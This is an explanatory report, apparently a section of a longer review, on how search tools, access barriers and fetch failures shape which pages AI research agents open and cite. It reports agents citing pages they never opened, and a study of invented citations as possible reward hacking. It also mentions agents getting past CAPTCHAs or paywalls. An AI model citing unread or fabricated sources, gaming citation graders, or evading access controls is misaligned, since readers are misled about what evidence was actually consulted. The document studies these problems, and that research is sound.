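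## How do search tools shape what agents open?

Most search tools include everything needed for a citation in the search results, so an agent can cite a page without opening it. How much the agent would gain from opening the page depends on how much of its text the tool has already returned, which ranges from none to about 1,500 words per result across tools.

### What one search returns

*InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent whose search tool writes its own snippets. The table compares that tool with two commercial ones and with the tools in *CITECHOICE* and *LongSearchEval*.

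| Tool | What one search returns | How to get more of a page | What a citation takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's web search | Addresses, titles and snippets | Open the page or search within it | An address from the search results |
| Anthropic's web search | Addresses, titles, dates and encrypted page content | Use a separate fetch tool, if the developer has added it | Nothing, because the tool attaches the citation |
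| *CITECHOICE* | Five results, each with up to 10,000 characters of page text | No way to do so | The ID of a search result |
| *InfoAgent* | Addresses, titles and generated snippets of up to 128 tokens (just under 100 words) | Use a "browse" tool, which returns one longer passage | Not tested, because its benchmarks grade only the answer |
| *LongSearchEval* | Up to ten addresses, titles and site names | Open the page, then read it or search within it | An address written into the answer |

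In the four tool designs that produce citations, an agent can cite a page using only its address from the search results. As far as their descriptions show, none of these tools checks whether the agent opened the page.

OpenAI supports opening pages only in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Agents built on its other models can write only from search results and memory. Developers can also set the amount of search-result text the model receives to low, medium or high. At a lower setting, the model may know less about a page but can still cite it.

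Anthropic's tool makes it even easier to cite a search result. In the company's main developer interface, search citations are always on, and they attach the page's address, title and a short quotation to Claude's sentence. Fetching a page requires a separate tool, whose citations are off unless the developer turns them on, according to Anthropic's documentation as of June 2026. Anthropic's Managed Agents product runs the same search without citations.

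If a developer adds both the search and fetch tools and keeps the default settings, Claude's answers include formatted citations for what it found in search results but not for what it read on the pages it opened. Claude can still type a link into its answer. The default might make opened pages rarer among Claude's citations even when it has fetched several, but that is a guess.

For security reasons, Anthropic also lets Claude fetch a page only if its address has already appeared in the conversation, in a user's message, a search result or an earlier fetched page. When Claude does its own research, it usually learns of a page from a search, so it could cite the page before it was able to fetch it.

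### Short snippets and long extracts

Opening a page can help an agent most when its search service returns only a short snippet. The search engine behind InfoAgent's tool returned one truncated sentence of about 20 words for each page. Zhang and colleagues found that these snippets usually contained too little information to answer the query. The snippets in Konitzny's recordings of ChatGPT's Deep Research mode were about twice as long.

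The long extracts in *CITECHOICE* came from a search service called Exa. The agent ran an average of 2.7 searches per question, which gave it a median of 12 different pages. If every extract had reached the limit of 10,000 characters, the agent would have received about 134,000 characters, or some 20,000 words, per question without opening any pages.

The same model, GPT-5.4, was also tested in *LongSearchEval*, where search results contain no page text. It ran 11.2 searches per task and read about 10,200 characters of page text, at most a thirteenth of what *CITECHOICE*'s tool could have delivered. The tasks were different and probably harder, so the tools alone can't explain the gap in searches. Still, the comparison shows that the same model can receive very different amounts of text depending on whether search results include it or the model has to request it.

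Long extracts in search results give an agent less reason to open a page. One *CITECHOICE* result can hold an entire page of 6,000 characters, and even when a page is longer, the extract gives the agent plenty to write from. Measuring the strength of this effect would require giving one model the same questions, varying only the length of the search results, and counting the pages it opened. Neither *CITECHOICE* nor *LongSearchEval* did this.

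### Two opposite designs

Zhang and colleagues built InfoAgent's search tool to return results good enough that the agent needs fewer further calls. The tool works in four steps.

1. A search engine returns an address, a title and its 20-word extract for each page.
2. A crawler, which is a program that downloads web pages, fetches each page and splits it into short passages. The tool adds the search engine's extract to these passages, because websites' defences against crawlers kept the main text of nearly 15% of sites out of reach.
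3. A keyword-matching formula called BM25 picks the passages closest to the agent's query, and also those closest to the search engine's extract. Two further models then narrow the selection by meaning.
4. A language model writes a snippet of up to 128 tokens from what remains, with the query as its focus.

The agent thus gets about five times as much text as the search engine returned, though this is still only about as long as Luna's median snippet. The text is also a model's rewording of the page. If the model drops a condition, the agent can't detect the omission because it never receives the original passage.

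The design also makes it harder to say which pages count as unopened. Before the agent decides whether to open any of the search results, the crawler has downloaded most of the pages and a language model has read parts of them. An auditor checking the agent's own actions would mark these pages as unopened, even though the websites' access logs would show a visit.

InfoAgent can still open a page with its browse tool, which returns a single passage of about 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The tool picks the passage that best matches the page's title, whatever the agent is looking for. In the invented migraine trial from earlier, an agent looking for differences between patients could open the page and get a general description of the trial instead. On a long page, a snippet written for the query might even contain a relevant detail that the passage leaves out.

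*LongSearchEval* removes snippets altogether so that the log shows each choice an agent makes, such as which page to pick and which passage to inspect. Opening a page returns only facts about it, such as its title, the length of its text and the number of links. To see any of the text, the agent must make another call, either to read up to 5,000 characters or to find an exact word or phrase.

In one recorded run, Qwen3.7-Plus searched for conference venues in central London and got the title and URL of a page about BMA House. Opening the page showed that the text was 10,376 characters long. The agent read the first 3,000 characters, which gave the venue's overall capacity, then searched the page for "delegate" and found the capacities of individual rooms. A conventional search tool might have shown the overall capacity in a snippet, and the agent could have stopped after the search.

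Removing snippets takes away an agent's easiest way to write about a page it hasn't read, but the agent can still base a citation on the page's title, its own training or information from another page. GPT-5-Mini read the least of the models, about 425 characters for each link in its answers, so it probably saw little of most pages it cited.

### Who writes the snippet?

Up to four parties influence the text an agent sees in a search result. The publisher writes the page and may also write a description, which Google sometimes shows instead of an extract. The search engine selects a sentence or two. In a tool like InfoAgent's, a language model then rewrites the selected text. The agent also influences the text by writing the query.

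The wording of an agent's query can therefore bias the evidence it gets. A search for "free buses increase ridership" favours a sentence reporting an increase over one explaining why the increase might have had another cause. InfoAgent's tool gives extra weight to the extract the search engine chose, because it uses that extract as a second query when selecting passages. Zhang and colleagues did this to find more of the relevant passages without the delay of generating several new queries. But if the engine picked an unrepresentative sentence, the tool will look for more text like it.

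Publishers can limit what Google shows in its search snippets. A rule called "max-snippet" in a page's code caps the snippet at a chosen number of characters, and a cap of zero removes it. Another rule, "data-nosnippet", keeps marked passages out of snippets. A publisher might use these rules to make people visit the site for the full story. But an AI agent can cite a page without opening it, so the rules could lead it to cite pages after seeing even less of their text.

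It is unclear how far these limits affect research agents, because they are instructions to search engines and an agent's search tool may take its text from somewhere else. InfoAgent's tool writes its snippets from pages it has downloaded, so a cap on Google's snippet would matter mainly for pages its crawler could not fetch, and only if the search engine behind the tool applies the cap. The documentation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's search tools describes controls for developers, such as lists of allowed and blocked sites, but none for publishers who want to limit the length of an extract.

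### Which page gets the citation?

When several search results contain the same fact, an agent has to choose which to cite. *CITECHOICE* tested whether a page's presentation affects this choice, using 113 pairs of pages. The two pages in each pair came from the same search and supported the same fact. A person who checked the pairs without knowing the outcomes confirmed 103 of them.

A language model wrote two versions of one page in each pair, with the same facts and similar lengths. One version was continuous prose, and the other had headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. The researchers also swapped the order of the two pages in the search results. They kept the rest of the agent's run unchanged and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again for each of the four combinations of version and order.

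| Change | Effect on the page | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Structured text instead of prose | 0.50 more citations per answer | 0.20 to 0.84 |
| Structured text instead of prose | 4.5 points more likely to get any citation | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Placed above the other page instead of below | 7.9 points more likely to get any citation | 1.1 to 14.9 |
| The same swap, in 56 new pairs | No change | −5.4 to 5.4 |

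A page received more citations when it was structured, but the answers did not contain more citations overall. The other page in the pair lost almost none, so the extra citations probably replaced citations of other sources in the answer, although this estimate is uncertain. In one pair, both pages came from the same publisher and gave the rule that a passport must be valid for six months. The agent never cited the first page when it was in prose, but cited it three or four times when it was structured. It cited the second page under all four conditions.

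About half of the extra citations were for the fact that both pages supported, so the agent was partly giving one page more credit for something it could also have cited to the other. This makes the number of citations a less reliable measure of how much a source contributed.

A page's position in the search results has a much weaker effect than ordinary search data suggest. Agents in the study cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the results, but only 43% of those in fifth place. Most of this difference seems to arise because search engines put better and more relevant pages first. When the researchers changed only a page's position, the effect was small. It was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the new pairs.

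Agents' choices also vary by chance. When the researchers generated answers again under identical conditions, whether the agent cited a given page changed in 15% of cases. Audits of two reports on the same question may therefore give different figures for the share of cited pages that the agent opened, even if it ran the same searches and opened the same pages both times.

The result on structure is solid for this set-up, but its cause is unknown because the two versions differed in wording as well as layout. When the wording stayed the same and each sentence was put on its own line, the page was more likely to be cited in the full set of pairs, but less likely in a repeated test on 30 groups of related questions. Publishers therefore can't count on winning citations by adding bullet points. The findings also may not apply to short snippets, which have little room for headings or tables.

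Agents that see only short snippets may rely more on the name of the site. Amani and colleagues found that conversational agents cited pages from sites that ranked higher, on a list of the web's most popular domains, than the sites in their search results overall. An agent can recognise a well-known site from the address alone. This is only a correlation, though, and well-known sites may also have had better pages.

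### Why do agents stop at the search results?

The search tool can't fully explain which pages agents open, because models using the same tool behave differently. With the same tool, prompt and questions, Sol opened 25% of the pages it cited and Luna opened 14%. In *LongSearchEval*, where 16 models shared one set of tools and instructions, the model that read the most text per run read ten times as much as the one that read the least. Two later OpenAI models differed in the same direction as Sol and Luna. GPT-6.1-Sol read about 26,800 characters per run and GPT-6-Luna-Pro about 16,600, although the latter ran more searches.

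Neither study shows what causes these measured differences between models. The models probably differ in size as well as training. The software around a model can also change its results a great deal. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved existing benchmarks to a common set of prompts and agent software. On one benchmark's web search tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose from 22.5% to 59.0%. Several things changed at once, and the study measured task success, not page openings. Still, a model that opens few pages with one tool might open many with another.

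Cost may well affect which pages agents open. Vendors charge by the token, and Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens, a large page of documentation 25,000 and a research paper in PDF form 125,000. Text also stays in the run's history, so the model processes it again at every later step. If a page has *p* tokens and the model makes *n* more calls after opening it, the page adds at most *p* × *n* input tokens. Over 20 calls, an average web page can add 50,000 tokens and a research paper 2.5 million. Vendors can charge less for repeated text, and an agent can drop old text from its history, so the real cost may be lower.

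The documents that research agents cite are often long. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna the full text of the documents it had cited in a ResearcherBench report, the text typically came to about 117,000 tokens. For Sonnet 5, which cites more pages, it came to 324,000. OpenAI limits the context window for web search, the amount of text the model can work with at once, to 128,000 tokens. Luna's cited documents would almost have filled that window, leaving little room for the pages it rejected. Sonnet 5 runs on Anthropic's system, but its cited documents would have been more than twice as long as OpenAI's window allows.

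These numbers explain why an agent might not read every source in full, but not why it would open none. In Konitzny's recordings, opening a page for the first time returned about 5,700 characters, or roughly 1,400 tokens. If Luna's tool behaves similarly, opening all eight or nine pages in a typical report would use about a tenth of the context window. Fees do not discourage opening pages either, since Anthropic charges one cent plus tokens for each search but only tokens for fetching a page.

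Token costs can affect a model's behaviour only through the choices of the people who pay them. Developers can set limits or write prompts that discourage long runs, and vendors can train models to finish quickly. By default, OpenAI caps the amount of search text a run can receive, and it advises developers to lift the cap only for demanding research that might otherwise stop too early. Anthropic lets Claude filter search results with code to reduce token use. Neither vendor's documentation includes measurements of how these settings affect the number of pages an agent opens.

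Delay might matter for similar reasons, since each opening means another request and usually another round of reasoning, and users of a chat product may not want to wait. The 1,600 runs in *LongSearchEval*, where reading always takes separate calls, lasted 39 minutes on average, though slow models and servers contributed to that time as well as page reading. An agent may also wait for a page and get nothing useful. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) tested page downloads and found that 20.9% of those that appeared successful lacked the page's main content.

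Search limits are a weaker explanation. The agent in *CITECHOICE* could run 15 searches per question but averaged 2.7, so it usually stopped long before the limit. Developers who use Anthropic's search tool can cap the number of searches in a turn, but that cap doesn't apply to fetches, which have no default limit. If anything, an agent that ran out of searches would have more reason to open the pages it had already found.

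Prompts are a more likely cause, at least for Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude fetches a page when a request points to a specific page or document, but not for open-ended questions that mention none. The questions in the study by Singha Roy and colleagues were open-ended, and the prompt asked the agent to cite retrieved sources but did not ask it to open them. A search result counts as a retrieved source, so an agent that cited only search results was following its instructions. The low shares for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 fit Anthropic's description.

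Anthropic's documentation also gives the example of a request to find recent articles on quantum computing and analyse the most relevant one "in detail". It describes Claude searching, choosing a result and fetching the full text, so a few words in the question may be enough to make Claude open a page. Singha Roy and colleagues did not test a prompt that asked agents to open their sources, and their results therefore don't establish how much of the low share is due to the wording. Sol opened more pages than Luna with the same prompt, so the wording doesn't explain that difference.

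Training could explain differences between models, but the evidence is indirect. Developers often train agents by rewarding good answers. If the reward depends only on the finished report, opening a page raises it only when doing so improves the report in a way the grader notices. A grader who checks that the cited page supports the claim would catch some mistakes, but would still give full marks to an agent that guessed correctly from a snippet. *LongSearchEval* checks each answer against the pages the agent cited, and a page that supports the answer counts the same whether or not the agent read it. This is a test, not a training reward, but training a model on such a score would not reward it for reading.

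The closest experimental evidence concerns invented citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether models invent sources because training rewards answers that look well supported. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it is meant to capture. Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, from base models trained only to predict text to versions trained further on how to answer. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate of invented ones in the further-trained models, but not in the base models.

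Naboulsi also built a simple grader that looked only at surface features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A grader like this would also favour an agent that cited ten search results over one that opened three pages and cited those.

Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", because the models may have been following the instruction to provide citations. To show that the reward is responsible, researchers would have to change it during training and compare the results. The evidence linking unopened citations to training is weaker still, since the study did not examine whether models read real pages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for their search tools does not describe how the companies reward their models in training,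 so outsiders can't tell whether Luna, Sol or Claude ever got a higher score for opening a page.

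## What happens when a page cannot be opened or read in full?

An agent that tries to open a page may get an error, a login form or only the first part of the text. It can still cite the page from the search results, so some of the unopened pages that agents cite are ones they tried and failed to read. Whether the failure appears in a log depends on what stopped the agent from reading the page.

| Barrier | What the agent gets | How the failure looks in a log |
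|---|---|---|
| The site's rules exclude the agent | Nothing, if its software obeys them | No request, or an error from the tool |
| The server refuses the request | An error code such as 403, "forbidden" | A failed request |
| A bot check | A page asking the visitor to prove they are human | Often a success |
| A paywall or login | An abstract, an opening paragraph or a login form | Often a success |
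| Text that a script adds in the browser | Menus and an empty frame | A success |
| A format the tool does not support | An error from the tool | A success for the website, a failure for the agent |
| A length limit | The beginning of the page | A success |
| A stored error | An old error message | No new request to the website |

### How many publishers block AI fetchers?

A publisher can ask bots to stay away by listing them in robots.txt, a public file of rules for automated visitors, but bots can ignore it. A publisher can also set its server to block bots, which is harder to get around.

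News publishers object most often to bots that collect training data, but many also exclude the ones that open pages for a user. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by a standards body for the news industry, covers the robots.txt files of 504 publishers. In late November 2026, it gave these shares of publishers that disallowed each bot:

| Company | Bot that collects training data | Bot that builds a search index | Bot that opens pages for users |
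|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot, 38.1% | OAI-SearchBot, 20.0% | ChatGPT-User, 24.8% |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot, 37.5% | Claude-SearchBot, 19.3% | Claude-User, 18.3% |
| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot, 29.7% | Perplexity-User, 18.7% |

About half of the publishers blocked none of the 63 bots on the tracker's list. Large news sites are stricter. The marketing company BuzzStream checked 100 top sites in the US and UK, and Search Engine Journal reports that 71% blocked at least one bot that fetches or searches for pages when users ask questions. According to Press Gazette, only 24 of the 50 biggest sites in the study permitted ChatGPT-User. Blocking is much rarer across the whole web, where *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 6.5% of sites disallowed ChatGPT-User.

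These percentages do not show how often an agent fails to open a page, because vendors treat robots.txt differently. In tests by Chen and colleagues, only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt before opening pages. OpenAI says the rules may not apply to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each request. A publisher that disallows both companies' fetchers will therefore probably keep out Claude but not ChatGPT. This may change. CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) reports that AI companies promised in October 2026 to honour a single standard instruction against some kinds of scraping.

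Licensing deals also affect which agents publishers allow. Dow Jones now disallows all bots by default on its consumer news sites, including The Wall Street Journal. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the newspaper makes exceptions for more than 60 bots. Three of them belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. Among 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites, only about 2% disallow all bots by default.

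Many academic sites block bots at the server. ImmuniWeb's *The Current State of Data Scraping on the Web* (2025) found such blocks at 25 of 34 top academic journals, 27 of 37 research databases, and 81 of 98 newspapers and magazines. ImmuniWeb is a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, and its lists are short. Still, only 8 of the 25 journals that blocked bots also named GPTBot in their robots.txt files, which suggests that counts of robots.txt rules miss a lot of blocking.

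A server can block a bot by name only if the bot identifies itself. The xAI requests that Chen and colleagues recorded looked like visits from ordinary browsers and came from over a thousand networks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identify themselves, which makes them easier to block.

An agent that obeys robots.txt may find unreliable news sites easier to open than reliable ones. Among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable ones disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) notes that popularity alone does not explain this gap. The difference in access is probably smaller in practice, because *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that both kinds of site also block AI crawlers at the server.

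### Paywalls and library logins

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a subscription helps AI tools find articles. The tools were asked to find articles that contain the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. A published review had already identified 102 such articles. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, searched once on the open web and once with a university library login.

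| Agent | Articles found without the login | Articles found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 of 102 | 82 of 102 |
| Claude Code | 15 of 102 | 79 of 102 |

The login gave the agents access to subscription databases as well as articles, so part of the gain came from better searching. Each agent also ran only once per condition. But the difference is large, and much of the gap between the two agents disappeared once both had the login.

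Some barriers were unrelated to payment. The American Meteorological Society makes its journal articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code but not Codex. Without the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles and Codex found 8. Google Scholar interrupted both agents with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from bots. The publisher's website for another journal, *Weather*, offers articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, which a text search can't read.

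Without a subscription, an agent can often still see an article's title and abstract, but these leave out much of the article. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which also searches the full text. The two services don't cover exactly the same articles, but most of the articles in the review mention the phrase only in passing, so an agent limited to abstracts would have missed many of them.

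### Pages that only seem to load

A silent fetch failure is harder to notice than a refusal, because the website reports success. Zhang measured how often this happens by requesting 10,307 addresses over three days in October 2026. They included 4,795 pages cited in ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers from 2023 whose claims experts had checked. Another 2,498 pages came from sites of varying popularity and from lists that sites publish for AI agents. The remaining 3,014 were random addresses on 1,507 sites, chosen so that no page should exist at any of them.

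Zhang requested each page with two programs. One simply downloaded the page, which uses the fewest resources. The other loaded it in a full browser, which runs JavaScript, the code many sites use to add text after a page opens. A language model then sorted the 4,560 simple downloads that returned a success status into seven types.

| Type of response | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | The article or product page requested | 3,575 |
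| Shell | Menus around a product list that never loads | 354 |
| Error or substitute page | The site's homepage instead of the article | 341 |
| Bot check | A CAPTCHA | 159 |
| Block page | A notice that the site does not serve the visitor's location | 83 |
| Placeholder | A hosting company's default page | 27 |
| Consent wall | A privacy notice in front of the article | 21 |

These counts include responses from the random addresses. Of the real pages that returned a success status, 20.9% were unusable. Zhang counted a page as unusable if it was one of the six types without main content, or if the download had less than half of the sentences and figures shown in the browser.

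The cited pages were among the hardest to read. Sites refused 25.7% of the requests for them. Another 22% failed for other reasons, such as dead links, and about 12% reported success without delivering usable content. The simple download got the main content of only about 40% of the pages. Many of the links were at least three years old, so an agent citing pages it has just found in a search should find fewer dead links. Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer accounted for 67% of the bot checks and block pages among the cited sources that reported success.

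The estimate of 20.9% is approximate. When a second model reviewed a sample from a fifth of the data, the estimate for that part fell from 25.5% to 20.0% (95% confidence interval 13.3% to 27.7%). All requests came from one location, and requests from a different network might meet more or fewer bot checks. The requests were also labelled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser, so the refusals do not show how sites would treat a fetcher that openly belonged to an AI company.

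The figure probably also leaves out many paywalled pages. Neither program logged in, so a site that showed both the same opening paragraph would pass Zhang's comparison. If an agent received only that paragraph, its log entry would look as if it had read the whole page.

Of the sites that answered a request for a random, nonexistent address, 13.1% reported success. If a model invented an address on one of these sites, a check that looked only at the status code would class it as a real page.

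### Catching the failures cheaply

Software can catch most of these failures without understanding the page. Zhang's best set of simple checks flags a response if any of the following is true:

1. A request for a specific page ended at the site's homepage.
2. The text closely resembles what the site returns for a random address.
3. The text is shorter than 930 characters.

Together, these checks caught 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. The 86% includes responses from the random addresses, which an agent would rarely request. On real pages, the checks caught 79%, about the same as a length check alone (81%). Length is a good signal because bot checks, block pages and shells usually contain little text. Most of the unusable responses that the full set of checks missed were shells with enough menu or licence text to pass the length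 limit.

Qwen3-32B, a language model, did less well when asked to classify the responses. It detected only 57% of the failures and classified most shells as real content. The test used only one model and one prompt, but it suggests that an agent can't always tell from the text alone that the article is missing. A trained text classifier detected 91% of the failures, but produced more than twice as many false alarms as the simple checks.

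An agent can use a flag to decide when to reload a page in a full browser. Reloading every page is slow, since the median page took 19.7 seconds in the browser and 1.6 seconds as a simple download. Zhang compared three policies on 920 pages whose simple downloads had been reported as successful.

| Policy | Pages with usable content | Pages loaded in a browser | Average time per page |
|---|---|---|---|
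| Never use the browser | 74.3% | None | 2.5 seconds |
| Always use the browser | 80.3% | All | 20.6 seconds |
| Use it only for flagged pages | 81.4% | 19.6% | 5.8 seconds |

Reloading only the flagged pages gave slightly more usable content than reloading all of them, because some pages worked as simple downloads but failed in the browser. It also cut the share of unusable responses that went through unnoticed from 25.7% to 7.8%. The gain in readable pages was a modest seven percentage points. The larger benefit is that the agent's software would detect most of the failures and could tell the model that it had not received the article. These results come from a simulation using the automatic labels, so a working agent might do somewhat better or worse.

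### What commercial fetchers leave out

Even when a website delivers the whole page, the vendor's software may pass only part of it to the model. Chen and colleagues tested this with their planted codes on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

OpenAI's fetcher downloaded files in all eight formats tested, but it accepted only web pages, plain text, JSON and PDF, and rejected Markdown, XML, CSV and DOCX. CSV is a common format for tables of data, so an agent with this limit could find a dataset and cite it without being able to read any of the data. Anthropic's and xAI's services read all eight formats.

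The rejections depended on the label that a website attaches to a file. OpenAI's service read a short document when the site labelled it as plain text, but rejected the same document when it was labelled as Markdown, XML or CSV. A publisher could therefore make some files readable just by changing the label.

None of the three services read text that a page adds with JavaScript. They also missed text that was already in the page's code but inside a script block, probably because their software removes those blocks before the model sees the page. An agent could therefore open a page that looks complete in a browser and receive everything except the table or paragraph it needed.

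OpenAI's and Anthropic's services found codes throughout pages of up to 2 megabytes. xAI's downloaded the whole page but read only the first half megabyte, and gave the user no warning that the rest was missing. Few pages exceed half a megabyte (the median homepage Chen and colleagues measured was 158 kilobytes), but long reports and legal documents could.

In ordinary use, an agent will see at most as much of a page as it did in these tests, because the test questions were about codes at particular depths, which favored searching the whole page. OpenAI's service found every code, but the number of tokens it charged for stopped rising as pages got longer, so it may have passed only selected parts to the model. That would fit Konitzny's recordings of ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, in which opening a page for the first time usually returned about 900 words.

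The services also differ in how often they retry a failed request. When a test site returned a temporary server error, OpenAI's fetcher tried again several times, while Anthropic's stopped after one request. None of the services waited the ten seconds specified by the site before retrying. A brief fault can therefore prevent Claude from reading a page. The user also pays for the failed fetch, which used about as many input tokens as a successful one in a test with a short page.

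### Old errors and old copies

An agent may still be unable to read a page after the publisher has fixed it. Chen and colleagues set up pages that returned an error the first time a service requested them, then replaced the error with a working page and tried again. They also changed the text of working pages to see how long the services kept using the old version.

| Service | After the publisher repairs a broken page | After the publisher changes a page's text |
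|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No new request for about 25 minutes. After that it fetched the page, but 70% of the answers still quoted the old error | Updated answers start to appear after about 30 minutes |
| Anthropic | No new request for up to about 11 hours, when the test ended | Outdated answers for a day or more |
| xAI | A prompt new request after a 403 or 503 error, but none after a 404 | Outdated answers for a day or more |

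The services keep copies of pages to save time and money, and all three gave one customer a copy fetched for another. Chen and colleagues did not report whether the services also share stored errors across customers. If they do, one failed request could stop many users' agents from reading a page for hours.

Old copies are common on real websites as well. When Chen and colleagues asked about 90 homepages that change often, Anthropic's service used a stored copy more than an hour old for 65% of its answers and more than a week old for 7%. This hardly matters for a journal article, but it can matter for a news story that the publisher has corrected. Publishers have little control over the age of these copies, because the services mostly ignored the standard instructions limiting how long a copy may be reused. Since mid-October 2026, Anthropic's fetcher has followed the strictest of these instructions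 on the test sites, though not consistently elsewhere.

A new request doesn't guarantee a current answer either. Even after OpenAI's fetcher had downloaded an updated test page, about 60% of follow-up answers still used the old text. The website's log would record a visit to the new version, so an auditor could easily assume the model had read it.

### What agents do after a failure

An agent that can't read a page may cite a different one. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 949 pairs of pages that a search had returned for the same question, where the AI answer cited only one page in each pair. A language model attributed the missing citation to technical problems in 23.6% of the pairs, such as blocked access, text that needed JavaScript, or menus and other clutter around the content. People who relabelled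 100 of the model's diagnoses agreed with it 84% of the time.

When an agent cannot read a page, it may cite another page that it can read, which may not be the best source. If the agent can cite straight from search results, it may instead keep the better source and cite it unread. Readers of the finished report cannot see that either has happened unless the agent mentions the failure.

A better response is to look for a legitimate copy of the same page. *AgentHeal* (2026), a test of how agents handle access barriers, accepts copies from open-access repositories and public web archives. It also accepts an honest statement that the agent found no permitted way to read the page. It penalises agents that solve CAPTCHAs, extract text from behind paywalls, disguise their identity or break robots.txt rules.

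These alternative routes are becoming more restricted. AI bots have caused slowdowns and outages at open repositories, and some repositories have limited automated access in response. According to Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories*, these restrictions have sometimes blocked legitimate scholarly services too. IPTC's tracker shows that about 11% of news publishers disallow one of the Internet Archive's crawlers, so the Archive's Wayback Machine may lack copies of their recent articles.

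### Auditors hit the same walls

Researchers who check citations usually download the cited pages themselves, and they run into the same refused requests and empty pages that agents do. If they don't notice, they can blame the agent or the source when their own software failed.

Zhang demonstrated this with citation drift, where a page that once supported a claim no longer does. For each of 6,156 pairs of claims and cited pages from ExpertQA, a language model compared the claim with the passage recorded in 2023 and with the page as it was in October 2026.

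When Zhang treated every successful response as the real page, 274 of the 1,254 sources that had supported their claims (21.9%) seemed to have drifted. But 217 of those 274 responses were error pages, bot checks, shells and the like. After removing all unusable responses, Zhang found drift in 57 of 981 sources (5.8%). The model's own mistakes may account for some of the difference, but most of the apparent drift came from cases where the auditor never received the real page.

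The problem can also distort comparisons between AI systems. Some answers in ExpertQA drew their sources from Google and others from Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. Zhang could retrieve usable text for about 46% of the Google sources and 33% of the Sphere sources. An audit that scored each system by how many of its citations could be confirmed today would partly measure how easy the websites were to download.

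Leaving out unreadable pages avoids wrongly faulting citations but can make the sample unrepresentative. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to download every page that ten AI models had cited in answers to 11,200 questions. They retrieved 231,105 of 396,670 addresses, or 58.3%. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, which often block bots.

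Seo and colleagues argue that their published failure rates are lower bounds because the missing sources are the kinds most likely to be problematic. That is reasonable for their measure of whether a source is suitable, since a forum post is often a poor source for a medical claim. It is less convincing for their measure of whether the model reports its source accurately. A model might summarise a short forum post more faithfully than a long official document, and this can't be checked for the missing pages.

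Access failures have inflated the results of other audits. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) originally reported that 25.2% of popular sites blocked GPTBot. It had counted 715 sites as blocking every AI bot because they refused AnswerIndex's request for their robots.txt file. Under the robots.txt standard, such a refusal means that no restrictions apply. The corrected figure was 16.8%.

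Naboulsi had a similar problem when measuring invented citations. A language model looked up each cited work on the live web, but its searches stopped working properly during part of the data collection. The model then failed to confirm works that did exist, so Naboulsi treats the rates from that period as upper bounds.

Using the page text saved in the log avoids most of these errors, but for Claude's encrypted search results, downloading the page again is often the only option.

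## Do agents tell readers what they have not read?

Readers can't tell from a citation whether the agent opened the page. Whether that misleads them depends on what they take a citation to mean.

### What a citation conveys

On one view, a citation only shows the reader where to check a claim, so it is adequate if the page supports the claim, however little of the page the writer saw. On another view, a citation also implies that the writer consulted the source, so citing an unopened page misleads the reader even when the page supports the claim.

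The two views differ most over the parts of a page that the writer leaves out. In the invented migraine trial, the full page showed that nearly all the benefit went to patients with aura. A reader who thinks the agent read that page will assume that nothing else on it changes the result, while one who treats the link as a pointer has to open the page to check.

A research report attaches sources to its conclusions, as a human researcher would, so the rules for human researchers are a reasonable guide to what its readers expect. Readers don't expect the same of a list that plainly just points them to sources, such as a library catalogue, because nobody assumes that the librarian has read every book in it.

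Those rules favour the second view. Under the style manual of the American Psychological Association (APA), a writer who has read Jones's account of a study by Smith, but not the study itself, cites Smith "as cited in" Jones and includes only Jones in the reference list. The manual's sixth edition also had writers who relied on an abstract add "[Abstract]" to the reference. Wikipedia gives its editors similar advice under the heading "Say where you read it", though they need not credit a search engine that led them to a source they then read.

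By these standards, many agents cite improperly. The main agent in Nvidia's AI-Q can link to an article that only another agent opened, which is like citing a paper after reading only someone else's account of it. An agent that has seen only a snippet is closer to a writer who has read only an abstract, except that the snippet is shorter and the reference does not show that the agent read nothing more.

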